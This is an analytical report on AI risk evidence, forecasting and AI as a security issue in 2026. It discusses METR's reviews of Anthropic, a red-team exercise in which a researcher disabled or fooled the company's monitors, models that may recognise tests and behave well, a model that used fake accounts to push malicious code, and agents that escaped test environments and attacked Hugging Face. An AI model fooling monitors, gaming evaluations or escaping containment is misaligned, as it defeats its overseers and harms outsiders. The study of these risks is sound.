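The company concluded that the overall risk was low. Its previous rating had been "very low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

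The reviewers' verdict fits the distinction between a true belief and a warranted one, though they do not draw that distinction themselves. They think the risk was probably low because the models' capabilities were limited. But they do not think the report gives good grounds for believing that the models were free of misalignment, or that Anthropic would notice if the danger grew. Similarly, a family whose smoke alarm has no battery may be right that the house is not on fire, but the alarm will not warn them if a fire starts.

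Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and gave the company the right to veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR has tested some safeguards more directly. Its June 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

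The public has less evidence than METR about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment for much of the case. That trust can be reasonable, since patients trust laboratory reports without examining the samples, but it depends on whether METR had enough access and independence.

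Behavioural tests are also weaker evidence if models can tell when they are being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned. A sound model passes a certain safety test 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned one passes it 20 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 percent. But if a misaligned model usually recognises the test and behaves well, passing 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute already disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed the tests.

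### Fast capabilities and slow evidence

An AI system that is safe only because its capabilities are limited will stop being safe once it outgrows those limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months, which would increase it tenfold in a year. On a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the public models of November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours.

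Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon also does not measure danger. The Federation of American Scientists points out, for example, that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model could help someone carry out harmful biological work. Low scores can also mislead, because some dangers appear only when a model has tools or a determined user.

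AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes nothing slows the process down.

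METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". The Federation of American Scientists explains that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to weak or misdirected rules, but one that waits may expose people to dangers that are hard to reverse once the technology has spread.

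If a study of a new model takes six months, then according to METR's figures the time horizon of the newest models will have roughly tripled before the results appear. Better evidence can usually reduce both false alarms and missed threats, but much of the evidence about AI concerns systems that companies have already replaced. Governments therefore have reason to fund faster as well as better evidence, for example by putting evaluators inside companies before a new model is ready.

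### Assumptions behind arguments for existential risk

Some arguments about AI go well beyond anything evaluators have measured. They concern existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in what humanity could achieve. In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions in these arguments. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries. They had 188 left after removing duplicates, 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a common coding sheet.

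They found several assumptions that recur in the papers, and they propose questions that readers can use to detect them.

| Common assumption | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| AI is in a contest with people, and games and benchmarks show who is ahead | Does the evidence come only from closed tests? |
| More computing power will eventually produce consciousness or self-awareness | By what criteria does ordinary AI turn into something more? |
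| The date or probability of a catastrophe can be calculated | What supports the model behind the number? |
| AI develops by itself, whatever happens around it | Does the argument consider chips, money, ownership and regulation? |

These are good questions, and the last is the most valuable. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the material and political conditions AI depends on. One exception was a paper by Thorstad, who argued that slowing hardware improvements and diminishing returns to research would prevent runaway growth. So far, METR's recent estimates count against the second half of this forecast. But AI companies still need chips, electricity and investors, and a shortage of any of these could slow them.

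The assumption about consciousness matters less than the reviewers suggest, because the argument that AI systems are dangerous does not depend on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they were conscious. A critic who shows that machine consciousness is speculative discredits a weak part of some papers but does not address the argument about control.

The reviewers conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should put first. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because a review can show that many published arguments are bad without showing that their conclusions are false. The search also ended in 2024, before the incidents described above, and it left out the books, blogs and non-academic reports where much of the debate happens. The reviewers acknowledge that their databases do not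 cover every scientific view.

They also advise readers to ask who gains from a claim, since talk of all-powerful AI can raise the value of the companies that build it. The same question applies to other sources. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded *Converging Risks*. Such an interest is a reason to check a claim but does not refute it.

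### Can anyone put a number on catastrophe?

The papers in the review contain many numerical forecasts. Several cite a survey in which experts, on average, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2061. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggests that building AI around language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make speculation look precise and make the people who produce them look like "experts" who can calculate the future.

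A simple calculation shows why the estimates vary so widely. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, such as companies building very capable agents, some of these being misaligned and safeguards failing. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming that the previous ones have happened, gets a total of 33 percent, while someone who gives each step 50 percent gets 3 percent. Both may also have left out a step. Fairly modest disagreements about each step therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the result.

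Friedman's argument for stating probabilities in foreign policy partly applies to AI. An official who allows a company to release a model has in effect judged the danger acceptable, and not stating a probability only makes that judgement harder to criticise. But Friedman could show that officials were overconfident because he had tens of thousands of answers to score, and nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in this way. Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions, such as what the next models will be able to do, but accuracy on those is weak evidence that they can forecast extinction.

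As with the gas storage, the exact probability often does not matter. Suppose a government values the damage from an AI catastrophe at 100 trillion dollars, and a 10 billion dollar programme of testing and monitoring would reduce its probability by a tenth. The programme is worthwhile if that probability is above 0.1 percent. People who put it at 1 percent and at 20 percent can both support the programme, while someone who puts it at 0.05 percent should reject it. People who think no sum can represent extinction will not accept the calculation.

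### Precaution and resilience

Supporters of precaution want to slow AI development before the evidence is complete. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and Mowshowitz now writes that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. He thinks very rapid progress would probably kill everyone. A more moderate supporter can make a strong case without that forecast, because some of the possible harm is irreversible, the evidence is slow to arrive, and the current reassurance comes mainly from limits on what AI systems can do, which are disappearing.

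Gardiner did not devise his test for reasonable precaution for AI, but it helps to assess this case. People clearly lack reliable probabilities, which is one of its conditions. The disaster must also be realistic. The recent incidents show that agents can get out of their test environments and harm outsiders, but the claim that they could cause extinction still depends on forecasts. The remaining condition is the hardest to meet because it requires people to care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. Advanced AI might greatly speed up medical research, and sick people have good reason to care about that. A delay of some months would sacrifice much less of this benefit than a permanent ban, so the test supports short pauses more readily than long ones.

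Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise resilience, society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued against treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. The Federation of American Scientists explains that, on this view, AI's effects will probably arrive over decades, as institutions adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three researchers call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would end in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable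 answers and on open-ended ones. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Resilience is especially useful under uncertainty because it does not require anyone to know where the damage will come from. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from criminals, hostile states, runaway AI agents and ordinary software faults. Like building codes in an earthquake zone, such measures reduce the damage without making the event less likely. They also benefit people who think superintelligence is not a real prospect.

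Their argument about pace is less reassuring when the danger comes from inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and no slow-moving institution had to adopt them first. Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving to recover, so it offers little protection against the worst outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists recommends resilience for when prevention fails but warns that it should not excuse dangers that developers could have prevented. A government can fund both prevention and resilience, although money and officials' time are limited.

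### Disagreements about fact, evidence and value

Both sides accept that capabilities are improving quickly and that better measurement is worth funding, so they agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Their remaining disagreements are of different kinds.

| Question in dispute | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI research keep accelerating? | Fact | Repeated measurements inside companies |
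| How often do agents break rules in ordinary use? | Fact | Monitoring and independent inquiries |
| Can institutions adapt in time? | Fact | Records of how quickly they repair known weaknesses |
| Must a developer show that a model is safe, or must critics show that it is dangerous? | Standard of evidence | Agreement on what each mistake would cost |
| May forecasts count when direct proof would come too late? | Standard of evidence | A record of how similar forecasts have done |
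| How much do future generations matter compared with people whom AI harms today? | Value | Moral argument |

The Federation of American Scientists lists six reasons why the camps disagree, including their views of who acts, which historical comparisons they trust and how they treat evidence. None of the six directly concerns values, yet values explain some of the fiercest arguments. Bareis and colleagues criticise longtermism, which they describe as the view that all possible future people matter more than people alive now. Many longtermists would reject that description and say only that future people matter a great deal. People who are not longtermists can also worry about extinction, because it would kill everyone alive today.

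The reviewers' priorities also depend partly on their values. They want more attention given to present problems, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups. Someone could share all of METR's views about the models and still agree with the reviewers, on the grounds that these harms are certain and fall on people who have had little say.

Suppose three officials accept METR's October conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but that the company had not ruled out misalignment. The first would allow the next model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The second would delay it until Anthropic provides better evidence that it is safe. These two agree on the facts but apply different standards of evidence, probably because they disagree about whether a needless delay or a missed danger would be worse. The third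 thinks their agency should spend its time on AI in policing instead. If METR's next measurements showed a longer time horizon, the first official might support a delay, but the third would still have to decide how to weigh a possible catastrophe against an injustice that is already happening.

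## AI as a security issue within and between states

Officials who agree about how dangerous AI is may still disagree about whom it endangers. If the referent object is a state, the main danger may be that a rival builds the most powerful systems first, but if it is humanity, the race to build them may be more dangerous than either side winning it.

A hypothetical case shows how much this can change policy. State B is racing to build a very powerful AI system, and state A is deciding whether to join the race. Each state rates the harm of losing the race at 10 units and that of a catastrophic accident, such as losing control of a system, at 100. Joining would cut A's chance of losing by 40 percentage points and raise B's by the same amount. The extra haste would also raise the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points.

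| Effect of A joining the race | For A | For B | For both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of losing | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Higher chance of an accident | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | +1 | −7 | −6 |

A government that cares only about its own state should join. One that counts harm to both states should stay out, and counting harm to other countries would strengthen the case for staying out. Even the self-interested government should stay out if joining would raise the chance of an accident by more than 4 percentage points.

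The gains and losses from the race cancel out only if humanity fares equally well whoever wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, thinks the winner matters greatly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as arguing that the "free world" needs protection and that the United States represents it against rivals such as China. If victory by a dictatorship would harm people everywhere, including its own citizens, preventing it would also benefit humanity as a whole.

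Some measures protect both referent objects. The US government could require AI companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that China cannot copy them. The same protections would keep the weights away from criminals and terrorists.

### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared. Some texts followed the logic of threat, usually with a named opponent, while others followed the logic of risk, with calls for regulation and monitoring.

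Two official documents provide the clearest contrast.

| Share of coded passages | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission's report referred to China 696 times. Most texts by scientists and technical groups instead made humanity the referent object. For example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

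Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate influences which logic it adopts. This is plausible but hard to test with these texts. A commission on national security will naturally discuss armies and rivals, while an executive order gives instructions to regulators. The two documents are also separated by four years of rapid progress in AI. Counting words can show how officials talk, but not whether anyone accepted their claims or changed policy because of them.

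The study's case for managing risks instead of naming threats therefore rests mainly on theory and history. Threat language can help governments bypass normal decision-making and divert money from other priorities. It can also intensify the AI race. At the extreme, a state might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from completing a decisive system. Many useful rules don't need threat language. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and drug and aircraft makers already face similar requirements. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells admit that risk language has a drawback too, because it can make insecurity feel permanent.

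### The case for security language

The best argument for security language is that ordinary politics is too slow and too weak. Legislation often takes years, while the length of software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months. A regulator who describes AI as one risk among many has to justify each precaution against the promised economic gains, and wealthy companies will contest each one. A government that declares AI a security threat can find money quickly, use secret intelligence and compel companies to cooperate.

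Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that treating AI as a national security issue can produce swift and effective action in some settings. They also think governments probably could not register, monitor and control every powerful AI system without first securitizing AI. Anyone who considers such control necessary therefore has a reason to want AI described as a security issue.

In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) defend fear, arguing that societies supported nuclear arms control and the ban on biological weapons only once they recognised the scale of the danger. They draw on Hans Jonas, who wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that it is easier to identify the evils we must avoid than the goods we hope to achieve. Shklar had a similar reason for building liberalism on the fear of cruelty. Kritski and Almeida hope that fear of weapons that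 choose their own targets will start a democratic debate about limits.

Fear can make people act urgently without determining what they do. A parliament that fears a rival's autonomous weapons may try to ban them or may order more of its own. Fear of nuclear war led to arms control, but fear of the other side had already led both superpowers to build thousands of warheads. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Such a programme would put resources and urgency into the race to build AGI. Treating AI as a security issue is easiest to justify when rivals share the danger, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, and when officials ask for specific powers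 to deal with it.

### Is the US–Chinese rivalry a security dilemma?

Kritski and Almeida describe something like a security dilemma between Washington and Beijing. Both governments recognise the risks of advanced AI, but each worries that restraint would give the other an advantage.

Both countries also have motives other than safety. Their companies would build AI for profit even if the other country did not exist, and both governments want growth and influence. If either government wants dominance for its own sake, reassurance will not end the competition. The security dilemma can explain why the race is faster and less cautious than either government would like, but not why the race exists.

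States can see part of what other states are doing with AI. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and anyone can test a released model. But photographs do not show what a data centre is computing, how capable unreleased models are or how an army uses AI. States may also get less warning than Jervis expected with conventional weapons, since a better training method could make existing data centres far more useful without visible change.

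Offence and defence are also hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Some uses are clearly defensive, such as repairing one's own software or detecting epidemics early. Americans are no less safe if Chinese hospitals become harder to hack, though similar repairs at Chinese ministries might hinder American spying.

### What national security experts expect

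Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Nearly half had worked for the US Defense Department. Fifty-four percent of all respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

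Among respondents, 57 percent thought AI would favour cyberattackers in the near term, although 81 percent thought every kind of cyber defence was very likely to improve. For biological and chemical weapons, 52 percent thought AI favoured offence. If these respondents are right, AI belongs in the most dangerous of Jervis's four cases, where attack is easier than defence and other states cannot tell the two apart.

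The survey is better evidence of what this group believes than of how likely a war is. According to the report's foreword, the sample size was meant to prevent too much bias in either direction, but even a thousand people from the same professional circle would share the same bias. Because 93 percent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, they may be better informed than other officials, or more worried. Even in a random sample of 111, the 54 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. "Raise the risk" could also mean a small increase or a large one.

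The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that also funded *Converging Risks*, supported the survey. The published breakdown of respondents' government experience covers only American institutions, so the results are weak evidence of what Chinese officials fear. Still, even mistaken beliefs about offence and defence can matter, as they did in 1914.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most survey respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of American global leadership in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people.

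### Reassurance and verification

In the survey's section on nuclear command systems, 72 percent of respondents supported confidence-building measures for AI and 62 percent supported red lines on specific uses. But respondents agreed that robust ways to verify AI in these systems do not yet exist. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to establish what the software in a command post can recommend, and the operators could change it the next day. Opening a data centre to a rival's inspectors might also expose commercial and military secrets.

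Some promises between states need less verification than others. A state has its own reason to keep a promise never to let AI launch its nuclear weapons, because an AI acting on a false warning could start a war that destroys the state. But it could gain a great deal by breaking a promise to stop improving its AI models. Limits on the race to improve AI therefore need verification most, and they are also among the hardest to verify.

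American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI in May 2026. They could start with exchanges in which neither side has much to lose, as Jervis suggested for other rivals. For example, each government could warn the other whenever an AI agent escaped from a test and reached foreign computers. Each could then learn whether the other's reports were honest before relying on it for anything larger.

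### Can commercial and military AI be kept apart?

Agreements would be easier to design if military AI were a separate technology. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) proposes such a division. "Low AGI" is a commercial product that companies design for many users, and regulators and the public can scrutinise it. "High AGI" is a strategic asset that states develop in secret for war and intelligence. Max expects military systems to favour closed, more predictable designs, and commercial ones to accept almost any input.

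The terms come from an old distinction between the "high politics" of survival and the "low politics" of trade. Max draws on a study of relations between the EU and Russia, which found that trade and energy cooperation continued through a deep strategic crisis. By analogy, American and Chinese engineers might agree on technical safety standards while their governments compete over military AI. The possibility is worth considering, although one case from another field is weak evidence for it.

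The division describes who controls an AI system, and who can inspect it, more convincingly than it describes two kinds of AI. Anthropic sells Claude to the public and has supplied American national security agencies with versions called Claude Gov. These versions have different monitoring and fewer contractual restrictions, but they are still general-purpose language models. Max also acknowledges that military programmes borrow commercial advances.

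*Security Rendered Total* (2027), the abstract of a talk scheduled for January, goes to the other extreme and argues that such technologies dissolve the line between civilian and military altogether. But people can still draw a line by contract or law, even when both sides use the same model. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who was entitled to draw it.

### Two declared threats

That dispute led the US government to declare an American AI company a security risk. In December of the same year, two AI companies announced a danger that their own models had uncovered.

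| | Supply chain designation | Cryptography statement |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Referent object | American troops, national security and the military's freedom of decision | Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography |
| Public evidence | A four-page memorandum that emerged in a lawsuit | Official confirmation, but no methods |
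| Audience | The public, federal agencies and Congress, then the courts | The US government, then the public |
| Measures | Bans on Anthropic's products | Secrecy and a faster switch to newer cryptography |

### Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use another law to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

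When the deadline came, Trump posted that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. He made the formal designation on 3 March.

Both sides appealed to security, but for different people. Trump and Hegseth spoke of the troops and the military's freedom to decide how to fight. Anthropic was concerned about Americans the government might watch, and about the grave consequences if Claude made a mistake while controlling weapons.

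The law Hegseth used concerns only the integrity of computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's evidence was a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that the model was a "black box" in hostile hands, and that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press.

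Judge Rita Lin found this evidence inadequate. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

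On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her conclusion that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for such punishment. Michael's message is good evidence that officials did not fear sabotage, since someone who expects a supplier to sabotage its software would not ask for more of it. It is weaker evidence against the milder worry that Anthropic might later refuse further uses. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer had raised this worry in another court in May, when she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

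The federal appeals court in Washington was considering a separate designation under a 2018 law, which it upheld on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks.

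The concern about reliability is legitimate, because a product that refuses an order in wartime can do damage even if its maker wishes the army well. Baldwin's definition of security would cover that damage. The known facts are less alarming. Lin's order describes one case in which the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Whether unreliability alone meets the legal definition is a separate question. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with the majority about that definition.

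The judges also had to decide which mistake would be worse. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. This comparison leaves out the effect on other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic now argues the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, also warns of growing uncertainty for contractors.

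Even if the worry about reliability was justified, the measures went well beyond addressing it. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth's order also covered contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic. Floyd's conditions for just securitization require measures to address only the threat that justified them and to do as little harm as possible. The law behind the March designation similarly requires officials to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no record of which alternatives they had considered.

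The two rulings concern different laws, so the September decision did not overturn Lin's. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is limited evidence for a forecast.

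### The cryptography statement

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* was published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before publishing. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies decided to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

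The statement combines the two logics that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells separate. Secrecy is typical of a response to a threat, while an early switch to safer cryptography is an ordinary precaution. The companies did not name an enemy or ask for emergency powers.

There is good reason for the secrecy, since publishing the methods could help attackers before anyone had repaired the systems, but it means the public has to rely on official confirmation. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. *The Record*, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. The United States had briefed the agency, so its confirmation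 may not be fully independent.

This testimony is still stronger than most official assurances about AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the expert survey found that the US government cannot verify claims by the leading AI companies. A mathematical weakness is easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, because a competent cryptographer can follow the argument or try the attack. The public therefore has fairly good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist.

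It has less reason to believe that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat, since that belief is partly a prediction about what other people will discover. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third company or a foreign government may find them too.

The word "immediate" also matters, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. If a hospital needs three years to replace its cryptography, and its patients' records must stay secret for twenty years after it sends them, the old cryptography has to hold for 23 years. A shop that also needs three years, but protects only card numbers that expire after four, needs it to hold for seven. Both can start replacing it without knowing which algorithm is weak, but if they cannot replace everything at once, knowing would help them decide where to begin.

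Silence also leaves people guessing. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the companies' research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, nevertheless fell sharply.

Telling one government about the weaknesses first raises the question of whose security takes priority. American officials can protect their own networks sooner, and they might also exploit the weaknesses to read other countries' messages, though there is no public evidence that they have done so. A delay in repairing Chinese systems may look like an advantage if the referent object is the United States, but if it is everyone who uses the internet, engineers in China need the details as soon as they can use them to make repairs. An American official who prefers to keep China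 uninformed is also betting that no Chinese model will find the weaknesses before American hospitals and banks have replaced their cryptography.
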